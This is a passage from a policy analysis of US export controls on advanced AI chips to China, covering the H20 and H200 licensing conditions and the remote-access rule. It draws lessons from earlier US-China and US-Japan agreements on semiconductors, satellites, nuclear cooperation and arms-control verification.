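Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when BIS sent the company an "is informed" letter. The letter required a licence for the H20 and, according to Nvidia's securities filing, for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. The United States raised its tariffs on China to 125% the same day. The US government did not publish a rule afterwards, so it could also lift the restriction without publishing one.

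Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later the company announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then suggested that the United States had allowed sales of the chip again in return for rare-earth magnets. Rhodium Group notes that this contradicted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had told the Senate in June that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths. Officials claimed for the first time that they had always intended to use the ban as leverage in negotiations.

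If the two cabinet members who deal most with China disagree about whether the H20 was part of a trade, Beijing cannot know what it would lose by withholding magnets. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, which are meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking permanently, from "transactional" controls, which are imposed to be traded away, but it could not say which kind the H20 ban was. Some officials probably saw the ban as foundational and others as transactional.

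In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. By then it was already doubtful that Beijing wanted the H20. China's 2024 energy-efficiency rules technically barred new installations of the chip, though China had not strictly enforced them, and its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws. Lutnick had made matters worse by saying that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

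### The H200 and its conditions

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington research institute, objected in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) that Washington was conceding a strong chip when it could have offered one between the H20 and the H200. The paper calls the H200 nearly six times as powerful as the H20. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the ratio is 6.7.

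The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips under the two performance limits from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Every sale still needs a licence, and BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year. Case-by-case review covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

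A seller's exports of each type of chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip went on sale. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, some 85% of them in the United States, so it could export about 850,000 to China. Including AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice CNAS's estimate of China's own output for 2026. If Washington also licensed older chips such as the H100, the total would reach 2.3 million.

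This quota is designed to grow with American sales, but it barely changes because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. CNAS opposes the sales but concedes that this limits the damage, since the American lead will widen if computing power in the United States keeps growing about threefold a year while exports to China stay fixed. It worries that chipmakers will use the H200 as a precedent for selling newer chips to China, which would increase the quota sharply.

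A separate supply condition could reduce the quota to almost nothing. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the technology policy think tank IFP, finds little evidence that selling existing stock would break this condition, but strong evidence that making new H200s would. The H200 and the newer B200 use the same memory stacks, which were sold out for 2026. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay 75,000 B200s. Measured in total processing performance (TPP), China would gain about 1.6 billion and American buyers would lose 2.7 billion, or 1.7 units lost for each unit exported. The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot expand production at all, so it is an upper bound. But BIS published no method for judging diversion,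 and officials can read the same condition as a formality or as a ban.

An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment of H200s before export to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first, and a White House proclamation puts a 25% duty on them when they do. Chips bound for American data centres are exempt. CNAS thinks this arrangement may be a way round the constitutional ban on export taxes. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, 850,000 H200s would cost $23 billion, and a duty on the full price would bring in about $5.7 billion. The duty gives the US Treasury a financial interest in the approval of sales that BIS is supposed to judge on security grounds.

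The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users based in China or six other countries. CNAS considers these conditions almost unenforceable inside China. It also stresses that the administration can change the whole rule, including the quota, at any time.

### Few orders

At first Chinese companies seemed eager. IFP cites reports that by January 2026 they had ordered more than two million H200s, over twice the quota and nearly three times Nvidia's stock of 700,000. Nvidia restarted production and made about 250,000 more.

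The Chinese government was much less keen. According to CNAS, customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary" and discussed exemptions for research and universities. FDD adds that Beijing planned to exclude the chips from its subsidy programmes. Beijing published no ban, and CNAS suspects the vagueness helped the government because officials could tighten or relax the limits from week to week before a summit. In early March, Nvidia stopped making H200s for China while it waited for Beijing's import approvals, and used the capacity for its newest chips. Later that month, Huang said approvals had come and production would resume.

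Large sales did not follow. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence but that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending the administration's firmness at the time, so Nvidia's forecast is better evidence. The company sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter it reported that month, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that its outlook for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

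Some buyers may have balked at the American conditions, which require them to disclose their remote users to a foreign government. But Beijing was probably the main reason for the March stoppage, because Nvidia was waiting for Chinese import approvals when it stopped. Beijing's reluctance is understandable, since a country that fears dependence gains little from a supply that can stop overnight. The United States had banned H20 sales, allowed them again within months, and published an H200 policy it could revoke at will, while a cabinet member talked about addiction.

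American debate about the H200 has mostly treated the offer to sell it to China as a concession, good or bad. China promised nothing in return for the January rule, so the offer is not yet an agreement, and Washington cannot claim a breach if Beijing keeps the chips out. Withdrawing the offer would put little pressure on Beijing, because China does not currently want the chips. An agreement would need a Chinese commitment, such as a published import policy or a minimum purchase like the one for soybeans. China would probably want an assurance of supply first, which the January rule does not provide. The H200 might still matter to China in a shortage, or if Chinese chips perform worse than expected, and CNAS thinks Beijing wants to keep that option open.

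### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that is unable or not allowed to buy a chip can rent one abroad. The United States long allowed this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully run a Chinese customer's work on chips that nobody could lawfully have shipped to that customer in China.

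A November 2026 rule closed much of this route, and Beijing called it a departure from the two presidents' understandings. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also runs the trade talks with China.

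According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. It also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers later, even if its current owner had no part in the original export.

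The threshold of 12 million equals roughly 760 H200s, each with a TPP of 15,824. That is a tiny fraction of the January quota of 850,000, but it is enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training V3, its model of December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200. By late 2026 leading models needed far more computing power, so the threshold does restrict work at the frontier, which is its stated purpose. It will restrict running models less, because a company can spread that work across unlinked data centres, which is hard to do with training.

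The threshold is also a fixed ceiling, so it becomes tighter relative to the best chips over time, as described above. It allows about 5,070 H20s but only 333 B200s. If the best chips double in power every two years from the B200's level, it will allow only 83 of them after four years. Chinese customers will then be renting the same computing power on fewer chips, while customers elsewhere rent more computing power.

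The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt, which leaves much of the ordinary business of Chinese internet companies unaffected.

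The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Public comments close on 19 January. Both deadlines fall after the December summit and the expiry of the truce on 10 January, so Trump could still raise the threshold or promise generous licensing as part of a deal. Nothing suggests that the drafters planned this timing, but it makes the rule easier to bargain over than a permanent ban would be.

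### The 1986 agreement with Japan

The United States has negotiated numerical terms for the chip trade before, with Japan in the 1980s. By the middle of that decade, Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and most American makers were abandoning it. American firms complained that Japanese companies were dumping chips (selling them below cost) and that Japan kept foreign chips out of its own market, where their share was about 9%. In 1985 American firms brought dumping cases on memory chips and a complaint about market access, and the US government opened its own dumping case, so heavy duties looked likely.

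The United States and Japan settled in the summer of 1986 and signed the five-year Semiconductor Agreement that September. Washington suspended the dumping cases, and Japanese makers accepted price floors for DRAM and for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. Every quarter, the Commerce Department calculated a separate floor for each company from that company's costs plus a profit margin, so an efficient producer could legally charge less than its rivals. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, also agreed to monitor the prices of chips exported to other countries, since buyers could otherwise have avoided the American floors by purchasing elsewhere.

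A confidential side letter covered market access. In it, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would reach slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, said this could happen, and welcomed it. American officials read the letter as a commitment. Japanese officials said that they had acknowledged the American industry's hope, and that private firms, not the government, bought the chips. The wording supports either reading, which is presumably why both sides could sign it.

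Within months, the Reagan administration concluded that Japanese firms were still dumping chips in other countries and that the foreign share of Japan's chip market had hardly grown. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, and Japan did not retaliate. The administration had assigned $135 million of this to dumping and $165 million to market access. It lifted the dumping part in two steps by November 1987, as export prices rose, and kept the market-access part.

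The European Community, whose computer makers also wanted cheap memory chips, challenged the deal under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization's rules. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's control of export prices to third countries broke GATT's ban on export restrictions. Japan had argued that MITI only advised companies, but the panel held that advice counts as a restriction when the government gives companies strong enough reasons to follow it. The panel found too little evidence to uphold the European complaint about privileged American access to the Japanese market. Japan then changed its monitoring of third-country prices.

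Memory prices rose steeply in 1988, during a shortage that the agreement probably made worse. American computer makers paid more, and Japanese chipmakers earned large profits. Samsung and other South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover, expanded. Few of the American companies that had left the DRAM business came back. By 1990 American chipmakers and their customers were jointly asking for a new agreement without price floors.

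The United States and Japan renewed their chip agreement in 1991 for another five years. The new agreement dropped the price floors and required Japanese companies to keep cost data ready for any future dumping case. It made public the 20% figure for the foreign share of Japan's chip market and set a deadline of the end of 1992, but stated that the figure was not a guarantee. Washington removed the remaining tariffs. The foreign share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. It is hard to tell how much of this the agreement caused, because Japanese industry was also making more computers, which used American processors.

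### What would work with a rival

Japan, which hosted American troops and relied on the United States for its defence, did not retaliate against the 1987 tariffs. China stopped rare-earth exports in response to just a warning about Huawei's chips. A chip agreement with China therefore could not depend on one side punishing breaches and the other accepting the punishment.

The way Reagan divided the tariffs would transfer better. He attached a separate, limited penalty to each promise and lifted one penalty when Japan kept the matching promise, without waiting for it to keep the other. In 2025, both governments instead targeted whatever would hurt most, including goods unrelated to the complaint. A schedule agreed in advance, such as a set cut in chip licences for a given shortfall in magnets, would at least keep disputes in proportion. It would also force Washington to decide whether it was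 trading chips for magnets.

The price floors used with Japan would not work with China. They depended on Japanese companies giving their cost records to the Commerce Department, and China's rules on foreign inspections make it very unlikely that Chinese companies would do the same. The current American rules avoid this problem when checking the chips themselves, since a laboratory in the United States can test an H200 without Beijing's help, but they provide no similar way to check what happens after delivery.

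A market-share target is more realistic than it sounds, because Beijing has more influence over what Chinese companies buy than MITI had over what Japanese companies bought. But in 1986 the United States wanted to sell more chips and had no objection to Japan using them. It now wants to sell some chips to China while keeping China behind, so any purchase target would also need a ceiling. If the two governments choose a number, the 1986 side letter is a good reason to publish it and state whether it is a promise or a hope. The current arrangement is already similarly unclear, since the White House's description of it refers to "appropriate levels" of rare earths.

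Companies and governments outside the Japanese agreement also caused problems for it. Price floors on Japanese memory chips opened more of the market to Samsung, just as limits on Nvidia do for Huawei, which also has a home government that wants it to succeed. The GATT panel's reasoning also applies to Beijing's unpublished advice to avoid the H200 "unless necessary". Such advice can restrict trade as effectively as a formal ban, but an agreement that covered only published rules would not cover it.

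## Promises about end use, and visits to check them

Every H200 licence depends on promises about who will use the chip and for what, and American officials can check those promises inside China only if MOFCOM lets them. The two governments have faced this problem repeatedly since the 1980s, as the United States released sensitive satellite, nuclear reactor and computer technology on conditions that had to be checked.

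### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In the early 1980s the United States planned to launch nearly all its satellites on the space shuttle, and it let production of ordinary rockets decline. After the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, satellite makers could not get enough American launches, and those available cost two to four times as much as Chinese ones, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). In September 1988 the Reagan administration told Congress that it would license three communications satellites, built by the US company Hughes, for launch in China.

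China's Long March rockets posed a difficulty because their boosters also served as its intercontinental missiles. In the *Memorandum of Agreement on Satellite Technology Safeguards* (1988), China stated that it had "no intention to obtain any unauthorized proprietary technical know-how". The agreement also set controls so that the United States did not have to rely on that statement. Americans with security training controlled access to the satellite around the clock and escorted any Chinese staff who came near it. US officials could watch by closed-circuit television. The aircraft that brought the satellite passed through Chinese customs without inspection. A Chinese driver could take the sealed container to the launch pad, but only under American supervision. If the rocket crashed, China had to hand over any wreckage it found without examining or photographing it.

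Hughes could give the Chinese only the data they needed to attach the satellite to the rocket, such as its weight, centre of gravity and electrical connections. It could not help design or repair the rocket. Washington could suspend or revoke the licence if there was clear evidence of a violation.

A separate agreement in January 1989 protected Western launch companies from cheap competition. China could launch nine US-built satellites through 1994 and had to charge prices "on a par" with Western ones. A successor in 1995 allowed 11 more launches to geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Kan (2003), in *China*, a history of the satellite trade for the Congressional Research Service, describes the price rule as a floor 15% below Western prices. The agreement's text, reproduced by Japan's space agency JAXA, is looser. Both sides would normally accept a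 gap of less than 15%, and a larger gap could lead to consultations if it remained after adjusting for differences between the offers. The quota was the firmer limit, since governments can count launches more easily than they can compare prices. Launches to lower orbits had no quota, but China promised that its share would be "proportionate and non-disruptive".

### The failure reviews

The two governments signed the 1995 agreement six weeks after a Long March rocket exploded with a Hughes satellite aboard, as the South China Morning Post's *Sino-US satellite accord renewed* reported. The Defense Department sent no monitor to that launch because it monitored only satellites that the State Department licensed, and the Commerce Department had licensed this one. Two more launches went unmonitored in 1996 for the same reason.

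Hughes investigated the explosion and concluded that high winds had crushed the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite. A single licensing officer at Commerce cleared Hughes's report for release to China without consulting State or Defense. Pentagon reviewers later found that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on the fairing and given them enough know-how to correct their models.

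In February 1996 another Long March rocket destroyed a satellite made by Loral, a rival of Hughes. Chinese engineers blamed a fault in the rocket's guidance unit. Insurers wanted outsiders to confirm this before they would cover the next launch, so China set up a review committee that was chaired by a Loral engineer and included Hughes. The committee met in California and Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese staff without an American monitor and, by Kan's account, produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. It doubted the Chinese explanation, which did not fit the flight data, and suggested that a different part of the unit had failed. On 10 May the committee faxed its preliminary report to China before any US official had reviewed it. Loral then reported itself to the US government. That October, Chinese engineers confirmed that the part the committee suspected was the one that had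 failed.

Loral settled with the State Department for $20 million in 2002, without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. Lockheed Martin had settled for $13 million in 2000 over a study of a Chinese rocket motor. Each settlement included money for the company's own compliance programme. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes.

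### The Cox Committee and its critics

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to investigate the satellite cases. Its nine members, from both parties, unanimously approved a report that went well beyond satellites. The report's most serious charges concerned the theft of nuclear weapon designs. It also found that Hughes and Loral had illegally given China information that made its rockets more reliable and could do the same for future missiles.

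John Spratt, a Democratic member, stated the limits of that finding more clearly than the report had. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he writes that the committee found a possible gain in reliability but none in range, payload or accuracy. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, though it thought the information could improve later ones.

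After frequent failures, China reported 28 successful launches in a row after October 1996. Spratt counts 28 American satellites launched on Chinese rockets, three of which never reached orbit. If every launch had carried a 3-in-28 risk of failure, the chance of 28 successes in a row would have been about 4%. The rockets therefore probably improved, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from American advice. The Chinese engineers had also tightened their testing and quality control, and they might have found the guidance fault themselves. An American interagency review in 1998 concluded only that they may have found it sooner because of the committee's report.

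Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence specialist and aerospace executive who wrote the missile chapter of the Stanford critique, considers the launch site separately from the failure reviews. The Cox Committee listed many lapses at the launch site, such as unattended documents and equipment, but found no witness to an actual transfer. Franklin concluded that China seemed to be keeping the safeguards agreement there. But Al Coates, an Air Force officer who had monitored launches, said that Hughes employees cared more about a successful launch than about security, and that his superiors in the Pentagon did not answer his reports.

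Coates noticed a flaw in the whole arrangement. Hughes, Loral and their insurers all wanted the next rocket to work, but the safeguards forbade them to help. Franklin argues that more reliable Chinese rockets were not a bad result, because they mostly carried American-built satellites. He has a point commercially, but a country that builds missiles and launchers in the same factories gets better missiles as well as better launchers.

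Congress moved commercial satellites back to the State Department's munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. Companies then needed a separate licence to take part in launch failure investigations, and they had to pay for Pentagon monitors. The United States had also used launch licences to persuade China to limit its missile exports, and sanctions over those exports blocked new licences from 2001. By Kan's count, China made no commercial launches between 2000 and late 2003.

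American manufacturers said the new rules badly hurt their business. Their share of orders for geosynchronous satellites fell from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000. Worldwide demand also slumped then, and other observers blamed that for much of the industry's trouble. James Lewis of CSIS adds that European satellite makers replaced their American suppliers to avoid the licensing conditions, and that some smaller suppliers left the business.

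### The nuclear agreement that waited 13 years

President Reagan sent Congress an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation with China in July 1985. It would allow American companies to sell China reactors and fuel, but it did not take effect until March 1998. Its provisions for verification were weak. It stated that the two countries did not need bilateral safeguards because both already had nuclear weapons, and it left them to arrange exchanges of information and visits through diplomatic channels.

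Many members of Congress suspected that China was helping Pakistan to build a bomb. Congress let the agreement stand but passed a law that kept it from operating until the president certified, among other things, that the arrangements for visits would effectively ensure peaceful use and that China was not helping other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and required another certification.

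The promises that finally let the agreement go ahead were mostly about China's dealings with other countries. In 1996 China publicly promised not to assist nuclear plants that were closed to international inspectors. The next year it issued rules on nuclear exports and assured Washington in writing that it would start no new nuclear projects in Iran. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998. The two governments timed key steps for presidential summits, according to *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007). They do much the same with the truce today.

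Both countries eventually benefited from the agreement. In 2007 Westinghouse, then Japanese-owned but based in Pennsylvania, signed contracts for four reactors in China and agreed to transfer much of the know-how for building them. The agreement expired in 2015 and was replaced by a new 30-year agreement. According to Holt and Nikitin's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), the new agreement allows China to enrich uranium covered by it to just under 20%, well short of weapons grade, and to reprocess spent fuel of American origin, which separates out its plutonium. The new agreement also had to reflect China's entry into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Congress could have blocked it but passed no resolution against it, according to a later edition of the same Congressional Research Service report.

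An agreement in force does not guarantee trade. In October 2018 the US Energy Department adopted a presumption of denial for new technology transfers to China General Nuclear, a state company that American prosecutors had charged two years earlier with conspiring to obtain nuclear know-how without permission. The department also restricted transfers to other Chinese buyers, and licences became scarce even though the agreement remained in force.

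### Visits by appointment

Unlike satellites sent to China for launch, exported computers stayed in the country. In the 1990s American officials wanted to see where powerful computers had ended up, but China often prevented them from visiting. The Cox Committee proposed stopping sales of these computers unless China accepted effective checks, including surprise inspections, by 30 September 1999. The White House rejected this as an "arbitrary deadline".

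The Commerce Department and MOFCOM agreed on a milder arrangement in April 2004, in an exchange of letters known as the end-use visit understanding. BIS uses pre-licence checks to look into buyers before it decides on applications, and post-shipment verifications to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer uses them as declared. The BIS export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing sends each request to MOFCOM, which contacts the company, fixes a date and accompanies the visit. The understanding provides for consultations if the two sides disagree about a visit.

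That October, Kenneth Juster, who ran BIS, said that visits were going ahead without "any resistance" and had found no diversions. The State Department's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) also reports him saying that countries can expect more flexible licensing if they allow access, but not if they obstruct it. In a joint statement that BIS (2006) released, the two governments called full implementation "essential" to their civilian high-technology trade.

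A clean record means little while visits are few. Suppose Chinese buyers divert a share f of licensed goods, and a visit to a diverted item exposes the problem with probability d. The chance that n visits, chosen at random, find nothing is

(1 − fd)ⁿ

If buyers divert 5% of the goods and inspectors detect half of the diversions they check, 20 visits will find no diversion about 60% of the time. With 100 visits, the figure falls to 8%. Advance notice makes detection less likely, because a dishonest buyer can return a machine before the agreed date. BIS made about 600 visits worldwide in the year of Juster's speech, across nearly 100 countries, so few can have been in China.

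When BIS cannot confirm that a foreign company is what it claims to be, often because no visit took place, it can put the company on its Unverified List. American exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that customer, and must collect a signed statement about end use even for goods that need no licence. In February 2022 BIS listed 33 Chinese organisations. Two belonged to WuXi Biologics, a contract drug manufacturer, whose shares fell by more than a fifth in one day. The company blamed the pandemic for the lack of visits.

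On 7 October 2022, the day of the chip controls, BIS set deadlines for these visits. If a foreign government prevents a visit for 60 days, BIS moves to place the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days, on the Entity List. MOFCOM then began arranging visits again. BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List that December and 27 more in August 2023, which implies that it completed checks on about fifty organisations in ten months.

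The threat clearly worked in getting officers inside. It was less fair to the companies, which could lose their suppliers because a ministry they did not control had failed to answer a letter. An officer on site can see whether a server is in its rack but will learn little about what it is used for or who is logged in remotely.

### Approved buyers and an exchange between enforcers

BIS has also tried vetting each buyer thoroughly once instead of reviewing every sale. Its validated end-user programme, created in June 2007, lets an approved Chinese site receive listed goods without individual licences if it keeps records, uses the goods for civilian purposes and accepts on-site reviews. The first five participants, approved that October, included SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and a joint venture that made aircraft parts. Within months the Wisconsin Project, an American research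 group that tracks weapons proliferation, objected that two of the five had links to China's military industry. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020.

By then the programme mattered most to foreign companies. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, used it to supply their factories in China with American chipmaking tools. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw their status at the end of the year. It called the arrangement a loophole that put American manufacturers at a disadvantage, but did not accuse either company of diverting anything. Both companies then received licences that covered only 2026.

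In August 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, set up an exchange of information on export control enforcement. Officials first met the next day at China's Ministry of Commerce in Beijing. Washington presented the exchange as a way to explain its rules and reduce misunderstandings, and Raimondo insisted that she was not negotiating over national security. Beijing wanted to discuss the controls themselves and the Chinese companies on American lists. The exchange gave enforcement officials in each capital a contact in the other, but it had no power to change a rule or settle a case, and both governments added controls over the next two years.

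### Who holds the goods, and who owes what

The satellite safeguards worked best when Americans kept physical control of the satellite, but they failed to control what engineers said in conversation. This is a discouraging precedent for chip sales, because the buyer takes possession of the chips and then asks for technical support. The precedent also suggests specifying in writing, before any sale, which agency must approve help after a breakdown. No one had clearly done this for rocket failures, and in 1995 one Commerce Department officer made the decision alone.

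Decisions in Washington ended most of the arrangements that collapsed. Congress tightened the satellite rules after finding fault with American companies and agencies, and BIS withdrew the memory makers' status for reasons of competition. Nobody had shown that China broke the launch-site safeguards, although Washington did accuse Chinese companies of breaking separate promises about missile exports. Congress fought over the nuclear agreement before it took effect, which probably helped it last, since later critics could not say that a president had avoided a debate in Congress. The agreement also had the advantage of covering power reactors, which are huge, stay where they are built and need fuel and spare parts for decades, so the seller keeps some influence. One surviving case is not enough to tell which of these factors mattered most.

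China's main objection to end-use checks is that foreign officials have no business enforcing their own law on Chinese soil. Past agreements accommodated this objection in their wording. American officials make "visits", MOFCOM hosts them, and the nuclear text treats them as arrangements between two equal powers. Article 38 of China's 2024 regulation, which requires MOFCOM's consent for such visits, put the same principle into law. Surprise inspections would breach that principle, so China would probably never sign a chip agreement that depended on them.

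Beijing also complains, with some justice, that the obligations are one-sided. China had to limit its launch prices and admit American guards to its launch sites, while BIS alone decides which Chinese companies to check and how to judge the results. The United States replies that sellers of sensitive goods set the terms. China now sells sensitive goods too, and its 2024 regulation created a watch list for foreign buyers who do not cooperate with Chinese end-use checks. A Chinese official who licenses yttrium for an American coatings plant can reasonably ask whether any of it ends up in fighter engines. If Washington wants regular access to Chinese data centres, it will have to decide whether to let Chinese officials inspect American plants.

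## Verifying where chips are and what they do

Governments often refuse foreign inspectors even when they are keeping their promises, so China's dislike of end-use visits proves little about what happens to American chips. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors learn about more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how the base is guarded. Inspections have to expose cheating without helping the inspecting side in a later conflict, which is sometimes impossible.

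### What inspection gives away

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. Monitoring deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and G is how much better off the cheater is after success than after punishment. The left side is what the cheater risks. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race. A successful attempt becomes public at once, and monitoring exposes a failed one with probability τ. Either way, the cheater loses S. The factor δ discounts the future.

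For example, if δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2 and k = 0.1, monitoring has to expose about 18% of failed attempts when G is 4 and 68% when G is 8. The inspected state's security sets an upper limit on τ, because if inspectors learn too much, their own government may be tempted to break the deal and use the information. When the required minimum is above that limit, no deal is possible.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials read the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem because battleships took years to build in the open, so ordinary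 spying was enough to check compliance.

For chips, the sensitive information is economic as well as military. A full list of China's large data centres would help a saboteur. It would also show Washington which Chinese companies are short of computing power, and therefore which controls to tighten next.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this problem worst. They look first at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A warship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. They then look at how widely armies and industries use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology will see a lot that is unrelated to the agreement. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states could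 accept intrusive inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Of the 24 weapon technologies they examined, five have fallen into it: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement reached on a technology in the zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, had major verification problems. In the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to ban the American space shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

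They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. However, their data exclude components such as microprocessors, and their forecast concerns AI software. An advanced chip is easy to recognise, but its use is hard to identify, since an H200 that ranks products for an online shop looks exactly like one that helps to design a missile. Checking a limit on where chips may be therefore doesn't require knowing what they compute, but checking a promise of civilian use does.

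### Monitors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Satellites alone could not verify the ban because the missiles moved on trucks. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American weapons plants, and Coe and Vaynman report that American policymakers decided they could not accept their own proposal.

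The treaty instead put permanent monitors outside one plant in each country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked alike from the outside, so a banned missile could have left the plant disguised as a legal one. The American plant, in Magna, Utah, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

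From July 1988, up to 30 inspectors lived near each plant. They watched the gates day and night and patrolled the fence, but did not enter the workshops. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to stop for inspection. At Votkinsk, the Americans later added an X-ray machine that imaged part of the missile inside its canister, enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the SS-25's design. They could also have a canister opened, up to eight times a year. In March 1990, several missiles left the plant without a scan during a dispute over how to operate the machine.

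The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, and the gate monitoring ended on schedule in 2001. Vaynman and Volpe see the end date as a way to limit how much each side learned about the other. It also limited the violations that monitors could detect. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. But even permanent monitors at Votkinsk would not have seen that missile, because a different manufacturer had made it.

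Missiles suit this method because they are large and come from few factories. A truck that could carry one SS-20 could carry more than a thousand AI chips. For chips, the method might work better at the entrance to a data centre. Monitors there could confirm that the servers stay inside without seeing who uses them, but they would learn nothing about what the servers do.

Better inspection methods only partly explain why Moscow agreed. Coe and Vaynman themselves say that Soviet political leaders also decided their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections to hide its own incompetence. How much danger a country sees in inspections therefore depends partly on its leaders' judgment, which can change when new leaders take over.

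### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the problem of chips, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary products. The United States and China both belong to it and admit international inspectors to private factories. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, so neither government has to admit officials sent by the other.

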